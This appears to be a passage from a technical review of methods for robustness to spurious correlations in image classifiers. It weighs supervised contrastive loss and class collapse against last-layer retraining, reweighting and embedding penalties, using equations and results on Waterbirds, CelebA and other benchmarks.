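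When every training example has an attribute label, group DRO can also be used, so the contrastive methods have to improve on it to justify the extra work. Correct-N-Contrast needs these labels only for a validation set, which is usually much smaller, and it came within 1.4 points of group DRO on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

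## Can pulling a class together do harm?

The SupCon loss is lowest at class collapse, when all training images of a class have the same embedding. Collapse removes background differences within a class, as intended, but it also removes every other difference within the class. This doesn't harm worst-group accuracy if unseen images also map to the embedding of their correct class. It can do harm if only the training images collapse, or if a later step needs the lost detail, for instance to identify the groups.

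### Where the loss is lowest

Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026), in *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, prove that the Khosla form has a single best arrangement at any temperature, in which each class occupies one point. This holds when the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are classes.

The proof averages the similarities over all reorderings of the images within each class, which cannot raise the loss because the loss is convex in the similarities. After the averaging, all pairs in a class have the same similarity. Raising that similarity always lowers the loss, so at the minimum the cosine similarity must be 1. The repulsion between positives in the earlier worked example does not prevent this, because it arises only when some positives are closer to the anchor than others.

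If the classes are equally large, the points also lie equally far apart. Let $v_1,\dots,v_C$ be the unit vectors of $C$ classes, and let $\beta$ be the cosine between any two of them. Then

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_{c}v_c\Big\|^2=C+C(C-1)\beta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\ge-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

A lower $\beta$ always lowers the loss, so the loss is smallest at $\beta=-1/(C-1)$, as Graf and colleagues first proved in 2021. Two classes then point in opposite directions, three classes are 120 degrees apart, and with ten classes the cosine between any two is −0.11. This arrangement is called a regular simplex.

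### What a collapsed class loses

*The Details Matter* (2022), a workshop paper, gives the example of a class of cats, some sleeping, some jumping and some swatting at a bug. They share a label, so a collapsed network gives them all the same embedding.

On Waterbirds, a collapsed network would put gulls and mallards at the same point $v$ and all landbirds at $-v$. The final layer could still label every training image correctly. But any classifier later trained on these features to separate gulls from mallards would give both the same scores, and with equal numbers of each it would be right half the time. A classifier could not recognise the background from these features either.

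Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, measured how much detail within classes is lost on CIFAR-10. They trained networks to separate animals from vehicles, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier for the ten original classes. If the embeddings had collapsed completely, the classifier could have named only one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle, limiting its accuracy to 20 per cent. Accuracy was 51.8 per cent with SupCon and 77.6 per cent with a self-supervised loss. SupCon had discarded much of the detail within each class, but its embeddings were still far from collapsed.

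The drop in accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-100, where training on 20 broad classes gave 56.1 per cent accuracy on the 100 original ones, compared with 60.5 per cent for the self-supervised loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that collapse is easier with fewer classes. If so, Waterbirds and CelebA are especially prone to it, because each has only two classes.

### Training images and unseen images

The Waterbirds task does not require telling gulls from mallards. If the network also mapped every unseen waterbird to $v$, worst-group accuracy would be perfect. But the theorem covers only the training images. A network could map the 56 training images of waterbirds on land to $v$ by memorising details of each photograph, and still place new ones among the landbirds. The contrastive loss would then be at its minimum and could no longer act as a regulariser.

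*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that this gap between training and test images can occur. In its model, an image is the sum of a class feature (dog or cat), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), an irrelevant feature such as grass, and noise. All combinations are equally common. The network is linear, $f(x)=Wx+b$, and the loss uses dot products and their squares instead of exponentials. If $v_{\text{sub}}$ is the direction of the subclass feature, $\|Wv_{\text{sub}}\|$ measures how strongly the embedding depends on fluffiness.

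Every minimum of this loss gives the training images of a class identical embeddings. At some minima, though, a linear classifier can recognise fluffiness in unseen images almost perfectly. There, the network offsets the feature in each training image with that image's own noise, a form of memorisation. But when the subclass feature averages zero, the minimum with the smallest parameters has $\|Wv_{\text{sub}}\|=0$, so unseen images collapse too.

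Minimising the loss therefore doesn't determine whether collapse also occurs on the test set. Xue and colleagues suspect that the deciding factor is gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. They prove that their linear model learns the subclass feature early in training if the feature's average is far enough from zero. In a simulation, the four kinds of animal were well separated at epoch 45, and the subclasses merged afterwards.

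A ResNet-18 trained with SupCon on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 behaved similarly. Its accuracy on the 100 original classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while its accuracy on the broad classes never declined. The link between this observed unlearning and simplicity is a conjecture.

In their comparison of losses, SupCon reached 26.1 per cent accuracy on the original classes, not far above the 20 per cent that complete collapse would allow. Chen and colleagues had obtained 56.1 per cent on the same task, but they also trained with a cross-entropy loss, dropout and label smoothing. Those additions or the different network may explain the gap. How far a class collapses evidently depends on much more than the contrastive loss.

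Ordinary training may not cause collapse at all on the usual benchmarks. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, started from the hypothesis that ERM collapses the training images onto class means dominated by the large groups, while unseen minority images stay spread out and end up misclassified. They measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac1C\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big),$$

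which compares the variation within classes with the variation between class means and falls to zero under collapse. (The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse.)

Hill and colleagues found no strong evidence of collapse on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments or MultiNLI, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values for training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other, so they rejected their hypothesis.

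This is reassuring about ERM but less informative about SupCon, which pulls embeddings together directly. The measurement may also understate collapse. For the image datasets, it used 100,352 features per image (2,048 at each of 49 positions). The classification layer of a ResNet-50 normally receives the average over those positions, and two images can have similar averages even when the birds in them stand in different places.

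### Spreading a class out again

Chen and colleagues counter collapse with a second loss that pushes images of the same class apart. If $i'$ is an altered copy of image $i$, the combined loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{spread}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_i^{\mathrm{one}}-\alpha\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii'}/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P(i)}\exp(s_{ip}/\tau)}.$$

The first term is the one-positive form of SupCon. The second term falls when the anchor stays close to its own copy and moves away from other images of its class. *The Details Matter* uses the same two terms, but there $\alpha$ multiplies the first.

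For two classes, Chen and colleagues compared complete collapse, an even spread over the sphere, and arrangements with each class at two nearby points. Two points per class gave a loss at least as low as either extreme when $\alpha$ was between 2/3 and a limit that depends on the temperature and dimension. They did not find the best arrangement overall.

Spread alone does not preserve subgroups. If a gull and a mallard swap embeddings, the loss stays the same, so a spread-out class could still mix its species at random. Chen and colleagues found that altering the images helps, because a network that treats altered copies of an image alike also tends to place similar images together. Without these alterations, performance fell by 35.4 points. Their full method, THANOS, also trains an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, to capture differences within each class, and attaches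 its compressed vector to the embedding.

They tested worst-group accuracy by training a first network on the class labels, clustering its embeddings, and using the clusters as groups for group DRO. The table gives the F1 score for recovering the true groups and the final result for the worst group. The worst-group results are accuracies in per cent, except on the skin-lesion dataset ISIC, where they are areas under the ROC curve (the chance that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one) times 100. The cross-entropy row shows an earlier method by Sohoni and colleagues.

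| First-stage training | Waterbirds, recovery | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, recovery | ISIC, worst group | CelebA, recovery | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.3 | 88.4 | 74.0 | 92.0 | 24.2 | 55.0 |
| SupCon | 47.1 | 86.8 | 92.5 | 93.3 | 19.4 | 66.1 |
| THANOS | 59.0 | 88.6 | 93.8 | 92.6 | 24.8 | 89.4 |
| None (true groups) | – | 90.7 | – | 92.3 | – | 88.9 |

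THANOS recovered the groups better than SupCon on all three datasets, but its worst-group accuracy was only 1.8 points higher on Waterbirds and was 0.7 points lower on ISIC. The gain of 23.3 points on CelebA is hard to attribute to better recovery, because cross-entropy recovered the CelebA groups almost as well as THANOS, yet its worst-group accuracy was 34 points lower. On CelebA, THANOS even slightly outperformed group DRO with the true groups. Chen and colleagues note that recovery and robustness are correlated without one causing the other.

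*The Details Matter* follows the same procedure without the autoencoder. It reports worst-group gains of up to 2.5 points on Waterbirds and CelebA but none on ISIC. If the baselines are comparable, the autoencoder or some other change in training accounts for most of the later gain on CelebA.

Both papers measure worst-group performance after clustering and reweighting, so neither shows how much harm collapse would do if SupCon were a regulariser added to group DRO with known groups. The closest evidence is from *The Details Matter*, where a linear classifier trained on Waterbirds embeddings had 4.0 points higher overall accuracy with the spreading loss than with SupCon.

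A further weakness of clustering is that giving more weight to outlying clusters could mean giving more weight to labelling errors. *The Details Matter* argues that common subgroups form tight clusters while rare ones lie further away. Mislabelled images also lie far from the rest of their class, and the paper uses this to detect them.

### How much spreading prevents collapse

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, found the exact minimum for a more common combination,

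$$L=(1-\alpha)L_{\mathrm{SupCon}}+\alpha L_{\mathrm{self}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{self}}$ is the ordinary self-supervised loss, which ignores the labels. With $C$ classes of $n$ images, a single number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 describes the best arrangement. The variance within each class and the variance between class means are

$$V_{\text{within}}=\delta^2\,\frac{C(n-1)}{Cn-1},\qquad V_{\text{between}}=1-V_{\text{within}}.$$

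At $\delta=0$ the classes collapse, and at $\delta=1$ all images are equally far apart whatever their class. Since the two variances add to one, any spread within the classes reduces the separation between them.

Lee and colleagues prove that the minimum avoids collapse exactly when

$$\alpha>\frac{Cn-1+E}{n(C-1+E)},\qquad E=\exp\!\Big(\frac{C}{(C-1)\tau}\Big).$$

For a batch of 64 images split evenly between two classes, the self-supervised loss needs more than 3 per cent of the weight to preserve detail at $\tau=0.1$, 26 per cent at $\tau=1$ and 90 per cent at $\tau=10$. Without a self-supervised term, SupCon has a collapsed minimum at every temperature, so these thresholds do not explain why Kutsuna's results varied with temperature.

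The proof assumes classes of equal size and at least $Cn-1$ dimensions, but the predicted variances also matched measurements on CIFAR-10 with a 128-dimensional output. Lee and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at $\tau=0.1$ and tested its representation on 11 other classification tasks.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
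| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4 |
| 1 | 0.830 | 63.1 |

Near-complete collapse lowered performance by only about one point, probably because of the projection head. Lee and colleagues measured the variance at the head's output but took the representation from before the head, where more detail can survive. In a joint objective without a head, as in Correct-N-Contrast, the collapse would directly affect the classifier.

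They also criticise the spreading term of Chen and colleagues. On its own, that term is lowest when images of the same class lie further apart than images of different classes, so they recommend the ordinary self-supervised loss instead. For spurious correlations, however, the ordinary loss also has a drawback, because cropping and flipping usually leave the background visible, and a network can use the background to recognise two copies of one photograph.

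Xue and colleagues prove a version of this for their linear model. If there are very many irrelevant features, such as backgrounds, and the alterations disturb the class feature but not the irrelevant ones, the self-supervised solution with the smallest parameters ignores the class feature entirely. Adding a self-supervised term to prevent collapse may therefore restore the information that SupCon was meant to remove. Neither study measured worst-group accuracy.

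### Unequal classes and unequal weights

Vock and colleagues prove that when classes differ in size, as real ones usually do, they still collapse under SupCon, but that the cosine between two classes then depends on their sizes, and small classes lie closer together. In a calculation for three classes with 100, 10 and 10 images at $\tau=1$, the two small classes are about 60 degrees apart instead of the 120 degrees for equal classes, so they would be easier to confuse.

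Waterbirds and CelebA each have only two classes, so the best arrangement is always two opposite points and this distortion cannot affect them. The distortion also depends on class sizes, not group sizes. A rare group shares its class's point however few images it has.

Their remedy, Soft SupCon, gives pairs from different classes a small weight $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The classes still collapse, but the cosine between any two of them is $1+\tau\log\varepsilon$, whatever their sizes, as long as the temperature is not too high. Setting this equal to $-1/(C-1)$ gives the temperature for a regular simplex:

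$$\tau^*=\frac{C}{-(C-1)\log\varepsilon}.$$

The paper prints the fraction inverted, as $(C-1)/(-C\log\varepsilon)$, which would give a cosine of $1/C$. For ten classes and $\varepsilon=e^{-1}$, the fraction should equal 1.11, but Vock and colleagues used 0.9.

They tested the prediction by optimising the embeddings directly, without images or a network. They used ten classes and varied their sizes from equal to the proportions 1:2:…:10. All classes collapsed in every run. Imbalance distorted the spacing with SupCon but not with Soft SupCon. Soft SupCon's spacing should also stay undistorted at 0.9, since the predicted cosine is still the same for every pair. The experiment confirms the geometry but provides no evidence about accuracy.

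The same framework suggests how to avoid erasing everything at once. When every pair has a positive weight $w_{ij}$ and the weights are symmetric, the loss is lowest if

$$\frac{\cos(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}=\log w_{ij}+\text{constant},$$

provided that some arrangement of vectors satisfies this. Equal weights within a class call for equal similarities and hence collapse, while unequal weights call for some spread.

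SpurCon, Nadir and colleagues' method, uses such unequal weights. In the earlier example, they were 2 for a pair that differed only in the background and 0.02 for a pair that shared only the label. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula would make the first kind of pair more similar than the second by $0.1\log100\approx0.46$. This is a rough guide because SpurCon gives no weight to pairs from different classes, but it suggests that SpurCon can bring together gulls on land and gulls on water without merging gulls with mallards.

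### What this means for the worst group

None of these studies varied the degree of collapse while keeping the rest of a group DRO set-up fixed, so the effect of collapse on the worst group is partly inferred.

Collapse should be most useful when the groups are balanced and each contains many different images. The background is then unrelated to the label, like fluffiness in Xue and colleagues' model, and a bias towards simple solutions would favour discarding it. Under ordinary sampling, the background predicts the label well, so the same bias favours keeping it. Balanced sampling only partly solves this on Waterbirds, because the network can still memorise the few waterbirds on land. Early stopping might also interfere with collapse, since the ResNet-18 took about 200 epochs to begin unlearning its subclasses.

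Park and colleagues' error formula weighs the distance between backgrounds against the distance between classes. They also point out that the worst group changes if the classifier begins to rely on the background in the opposite direction. The groups that were common in training, such as waterbirds on water, then have the higher error, so there is no benefit in pushing past the point where the classifier ignores the background.

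Losing the differences between species should be harmless if the task is fixed, the groups are known and unseen images come from the same distribution as the training images. It does harm when someone must infer the groups from the embeddings, as SupCon's lower recovery scores on Waterbirds and CelebA indicate, or wants to reuse the network for finer labels. A simple check is to compare the spread within each group on training and held-out images. If the 56 training images of waterbirds on land cluster tightly with their class but held-out ones do not, a larger contrastive coefficient is unlikely to help.

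## Do other ways of shaping or reusing representations work better?

On the usual image benchmarks, the embedding mostly does not need to be repaired with a contrastive loss. Training a new last layer for an ERM network on a small group-balanced dataset brings the network within about two points of group DRO. Changing the embedding can still be useful when the network has learned the genuine feature poorly, or when a group is almost absent from training. Two recent penalties change the embedding without comparing pairs of examples, but neither was tested against SupCon in the paper that introduced it.

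### Retraining only the last layer

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed in 2022, leaves the embedding as it is and replaces the classification layer.

1. Train a network with ERM, discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
2. From held-out data with group labels, draw the same number of examples from every group, so that the spurious attribute no longer predicts the label.
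3. Compute the embeddings of these examples and fit a logistic regression to them.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the resulting weights.

The method relies on ERM having learned both the bird and the background, and only giving the background too much weight in the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this with DFR in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. If group DRO teaches a network more about the genuine feature than ERM does, its embeddings should still give higher worst-group accuracy after DFR retrains the last layer of both networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent before and after retraining. The group DRO runs used early stopping, and CivilComments has four groups here.

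| Dataset | ERM | ERM, new last layer | Group DRO | Group DRO, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| CelebA | 44 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| MultiNLI | 67 | 73 | 74 | 73 |
| CivilComments | 61 | 79 | 80 | 77 |

After retraining, group DRO was at most two points ahead of ERM, and on Waterbirds and CivilComments it was slightly behind. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by finding a better last layer. The best group DRO runs gained nothing from retraining, which fits this explanation.

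Their results also show that the decline late in training can come from the classifier alone. Without early stopping, group DRO ended at 66 per cent on CelebA, but replacing the network's last layer raised this to 90, because the embedding still contained the information about hair colour. In Kutsuna's experiments, much of SupCon's benefit came from limiting a similar decline. A new last layer might have reversed that decline afterwards, although Kutsuna's networks started from random parameters and most of theirs did not.

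The experiment compared ERM with several forms of reweighting but did not include a contrastive loss or any other penalty on the embedding, so it does not show whether SupCon produces better embeddings than ERM. The closest evidence is a table in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023), which collects published results for the same pretrained ResNet-50. DFR reached 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.3 on CelebA, against 88.5 and 88.8 for Correct-N-Contrast. Both methods need group labels only outside the training set, but DFR fits its last layer to those labelled images, whereas Correct-N-Contrast uses them only to choose settings. SpurCon's comparison with a reweighted linear classifier also suggested that much of the gain can be had without changing the embedding.

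Waterbirds in particular is a weak test of how well a method learns features, because ImageNet contains many birds and networks pretrained on it can already recognise them. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet and, without fine-tuning it on Waterbirds, fitted a last layer to balanced validation images. This network reached 88.2 per cent, about the same as Correct-N-Contrast after fine-tuning the whole network. With fine-tuning, DFR reached 92.9 per cent. Fine-tuning a larger network, ConvNext Large, raised the figure only from 94.0 to 94.3 per cent.

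### Where a new last layer is not enough

A last layer can only use what the embedding contains. When Izmailov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random parameters, DFR scored 56 per cent on Waterbirds, hardly better than guessing between two classes. With ImageNet pretraining, it scored 94 per cent. On a set of satellite photographs with 62 classes, it scored 28 per cent from the random start and 44 per cent with pretraining. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the random start lowered the score by only about two points. Pretraining therefore matters most when the new dataset is too small for the network to learn the feature from it alone.

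Group DRO did outperform DFR on Park and colleagues' Colored MNIST with an 80 per cent correlation, reaching 73.1 per cent worst-group accuracy against DFR's 67.3. ERM reached only 30.9, so retraining the last layer closed most of the gap between ERM and group DRO. Group DRO may also have an advantage on MultiNLI, where Qiu and colleagues list it at 77.7 per cent and DFR at 74.7, though the two figures come from different papers.

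DFR also needs enough balanced data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that the smallest group limits the size of every other group in the balanced set. If one group has only ten examples, a four-group task leaves 40 examples to train a layer with thousands of weights, and if a group is missing altogether, balancing is impossible. Qiu and colleagues tested DFR on Waterbirds with only five group-labelled images, and it did worse than ERM.

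Qiu and colleagues avoid group labels in the fitting step. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains an ERM network on 80 per cent of the training data and refits the last layer on the remaining 20 per cent. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the ERM network gives to the correct label of example $i$, the example's weight is

$$\mu_i\propto\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class and $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count. At $\gamma=4$, an image with $\hat p=0.1$ has about 30 times the weight of an image of the same class with $\hat p=0.95$. Because the network has not trained on these images, it has not memorised them, and its errors still point to the rare groups.

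AFR reached 90.4 per cent on Waterbirds, slightly above Correct-N-Contrast, but only 82.0 per cent on CelebA, almost seven points below. The second-worst CelebA group is 14 times as large as the worst and receives most of the extra weight. With weights based on the true groups, the same procedure reached 86 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also trained a neural network to find better weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either. CelebA is thus the strongest evidence here for using a contrastive method when the training data have no group labels.

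### Penalising reliance on the spurious direction

Park and colleagues' formula for the worst-group error, introduced earlier in terms of two distances, shows what a new last layer can and cannot repair. Let $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ be the difference between the mean embeddings of the two classes on the same background, and $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ the difference between the two backgrounds within a class. If $\beta$ is the classifier's weight vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the embeddings within a group, then

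$$E_{\mathrm{wg}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}-\beta^\top\Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\,\|\beta\|_\Sigma}\right),\qquad \|\beta\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{\beta^\top\Sigma\beta},$$

as long as the rare groups are the worst ones. The classifier determines $\beta$, and the network below it determines the two differences.

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for the bird and one for the background, each with a standard deviation of 1 within every group. The classes are 3 apart on the first coordinate, and the backgrounds are 2 apart on the second. When the rare groups are almost absent from the training data, ERM learns weights proportional to $(3,2)$, which give an error of 3.6 per cent on the common groups and 24.4 per cent on the rare ones. Weights of $(1,0)$ ignore the background and give an error of 6.7 per cent on every group, without any change to the embedding. DFR is designed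 to find this solution. But if the classes were only 1 apart, these weights would give an error of 30.9 per cent, and only a better embedding could lower it.

The two penalties that Park and colleagues add to group DRO, in a method they call SCER, aim to improve both parts at once. SCER computes the mean embedding of each group during training and minimises

$$L=\sum_g q_gL_g+\lambda_{\text{spur}}L_{\text{spur}}-\lambda_{\text{core}}L_{\text{core}},\qquad L_{\text{spur}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\beta_j^\top\Delta_{\text{spur}}}{\|\beta_j\|_\Sigma}.$$

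Here $\beta_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$, $m$ is the number of classes, and $L_{\text{core}}$ has the same form but uses $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. With more than two groups, the method averages the differences over classes and backgrounds.

The penalty as printed does not closely match the theorem. With two classes, cross-entropy pushes $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ in opposite directions, and if they are exact opposites, the two terms in the average cancel and both penalties are zero. The definition also takes the absolute value of each coordinate of the differences, which removes signs on which the theorem depends. The code may handle this differently, but good results with SCER do not by themselves confirm the formula.

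The assumption of equal covariance is also doubtful. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that minority groups vary more along their main direction of variation than majority groups of the same class. In the example above, if the rare groups' scores varied 20 per cent more, their error under ERM would be 28 per cent instead of 24 per cent.

SCER's advantage over group DRO depends heavily on which group DRO results it is compared with. Park and colleagues took those results from two earlier benchmarks and followed the set-up of each. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. CivilComments has 16 groups in the first comparison and four in the second.

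| Dataset | Group DRO, first benchmark | SCER | Group DRO with early stopping, second benchmark | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.7 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 91.4 | 90.6 | 91.9 |
| MultiNLI | 76.0 | 76.8 | 73.5 | 77.9 |
| CivilComments | 70.6 | 74.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 |

On Waterbirds, the gain shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.0 when group DRO stops early. On CelebA, the gain in the second comparison is 1.3 points, less than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.6. On MultiNLI, the gain instead grows from 0.8 points to 4.4, but Sagawa and colleagues had already reached 77.7 per cent there with group DRO, so the larger gain probably reflects a weak baseline. The gain on CivilComments is more consistent, at 2.5 to 3.4 points.

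The clearest evidence for SCER comes from Colored MNIST, where Park and colleagues ran group DRO themselves. At correlations of 80 and 90 per cent, SCER gained half a point or less over group DRO. At 99 per cent, when the smallest group had 138 of the 30,000 training images, SCER reached 56.0 per cent and group DRO reached 38.7. The penalty on the embedding helped most when group DRO had little to reweight, as in their test with one group removed.

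### Pulling the group centres together

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, use a simpler penalty. For each class, it measures the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the examples with and without the spurious attribute $s$:

$$L_{\text{centre}}=\frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\|\mu_{c,\,s=1}-\mu_{c,\,s=0}\|^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ the number of dimensions. This penalty is zero whenever the centres coincide, however widely the embeddings spread around them. It therefore does not push a class towards collapse, as SupCon does. It also responds only to the separation between groups, whereas the alignment loss of Zhang and colleagues mixes this separation with the ordinary variation inside a group. Like the alignment loss, though, it has no negatives and can fall simply because all the embeddings shrink.

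Comparing centres within a class is essential. MMD, one of the methods in Park and colleagues' benchmark, makes the embeddings of different domains similar regardless of label. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 24.4 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for ERM. Blond hair is much more common among the women in CelebA, so matching the overall distributions for men and women probably gives some blond and non-blond people similar embeddings.

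Rare groups cause a practical difficulty because, if a batch contains fewer than two examples of a group, the method replaces that group's centre with a stored running average that carries no gradient. With ordinary sampling and batches of 128, this would happen for waterbirds on land in about 56 per cent of batches. In those batches, the penalty can only move the waterbirds on water towards an older estimate of the centre of the waterbirds on land.

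Deng and colleagues added the penalty to both DFR and group DRO in the same code, so their comparison is fairer than most. Two of the tasks are new. The smiling task uses CelebA and has eight groups, with gender and age as spurious attributes. In UrbanCars, the network classifies cars as urban or country when both the background and a second object correlate with the label. Worst-group accuracies in per cent were as follows.

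| Task | DFR | DFR with penalty | Group DRO | Group DRO with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.3 | 91.4 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| CelebA hair colour, ResNet-18 | 80.6 | 81.9 | 86.3 | 88.0 |
| CelebA hair colour, ResNet-50 | 81.3 | 85.4 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| CelebA smiling | 73.9 | 75.7 | 55.7 | 68.3 |
| UrbanCars | 78.1 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 87.5 |

Adding the penalty to group DRO gained 12.5 points on the smiling task and 13.3 on UrbanCars, but only 0.5 to 1.7 points elsewhere. Deng and colleagues chose the checkpoint by average accuracy on the two tasks with large gains. For hair colour and Waterbirds they chose it by worst-group accuracy, as is usual with group DRO. Some of the large gains may therefore come from poorly chosen group DRO checkpoints. On the smiling task, DFR without the penalty beat group DRO with it by more than five points.

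The reporting also contains errors. One table lists group DRO's network for the smiling task as a ResNet-50 and another lists it as a ResNet-18. On UrbanCars, group DRO's reported overall accuracy equals its worst-group accuracy, both with and without the penalty, which is possible only if all groups had the same accuracy. The comparison may also underrate DFR on hair colour, where its 81.3 per cent with a ResNet-50 is seven points below the result that Qiu and colleagues list.

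The more informative experiment tested whether the embedding itself changed. Deng and colleagues froze the hair-colour networks and trained a new last layer on the ordinary, unbalanced data. The group DRO network's score fell from 86.3 to 40.7 per cent, close to an ERM network's 40.0. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO mostly improves the last layer. With the centre penalty, the score was 64.1 per cent, so the new classifier relied less on gender.

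The advantage mostly disappears if the new last layer is trained on balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was then 84.4 per cent with the penalty and 81.3 per cent without it, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 2.2. The advantage also disappeared after 30 more epochs of ordinary training of the whole network, when the two networks scored 44.4 and 42.6 per cent. The penalty is most useful for people who will reuse a frozen embedding and cannot balance the data for the new classifier.

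Equal centres also leave information about gender in the embedding. A linear classifier could still recognise gender in 72.2 per cent of test images, compared with 92.5 per cent without the penalty. Always answering "woman" would be right for 58 per cent of the training images. The penalty removed other detail too. Accuracy at recognising lipstick from the frozen embedding fell from 88.4 to 67.8 per cent, while accuracy for an open mouth, which is only weakly related to gender, hardly changed.

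### Labels, cost and tuning

The experiments do not show whether these penalties work better than SupCon. Park and colleagues did not compare their method with any contrastive method, and Deng and colleagues tested neither Correct-N-Contrast nor SCER. Kutsuna's results for group DRO with SupCon come from a ResNet-18 trained from random parameters, so comparing them with results from pretrained networks would mostly measure the effect of pretraining.

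| Method | Group labels | Computing | Main settings | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Held-out data, for fitting the last layer | One small fit after ERM | Strength of regularisation | Pretrained and random |
| AFR | Validation data, for tuning | 6 per cent more than ERM | $\gamma$ and a penalty on changing the last layer | Pretrained |
| Correct-N-Contrast | Validation data, for tuning | 550 per cent more than ERM | Weight decay of the first model, temperature, coefficient, number of pairs | Pretrained |
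| Group DRO with SupCon | All training data | Extra head and stored vectors | Coefficient and temperature, besides those of group DRO | Random ResNet-18 |
| SCER | All training data | 8 per cent more per step than group DRO | Two coefficients, besides those of group DRO | Pretrained |
| Group DRO with centre penalty | All training data, for every attribute | Group means in each batch | Coefficient and its schedule, besides those of group DRO | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 |

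The figures for AFR and Correct-N-Contrast are averages that Qiu and colleagues measured across several datasets. Correct-N-Contrast requires two full training runs as well as the contrastive loss, so adding SupCon to a single group DRO run should take less compute. Park and colleagues report a longer time per step for DFR than for SCER, but time per step is a poor guide to DFR's total compute, because refitting a last layer often takes less than a minute once the embeddings are stored.

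That speed matters most for tuning. DFR and AFR can reuse one trained network for every setting of the last layer, so trying 20 settings takes little more time than trying one. A contrastive loss or a penalty on the embedding requires retraining the network for each setting. SCER seems fairly insensitive to its coefficients, since its worst-group accuracy on CelebA stayed between 90.7 and 91.4 per cent across those tested. The centre penalty can be more sensitive. In a sweep that used one random seed and did not include group DRO, raising the penalty's coefficient from 20 to 30 improved ERM by three points but reduced another method, DebiAN, from 77.2 to 46.7 per cent.

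Group labels for training can be inferred instead of supplied by people. Park and colleagues combined SCER with a method that infers them, on a Colored MNIST task where about 70 per cent of the inferred labels were correct. Average test accuracy was 65.1 per cent, against 54.6 per cent for group DRO with the same inferred labels. Settings are harder to choose without labels. As Delzer and Bender note, a validation set with very few minority examples makes that choice unreliable, and this affects a last-layer fit as much as a contrastive loss.
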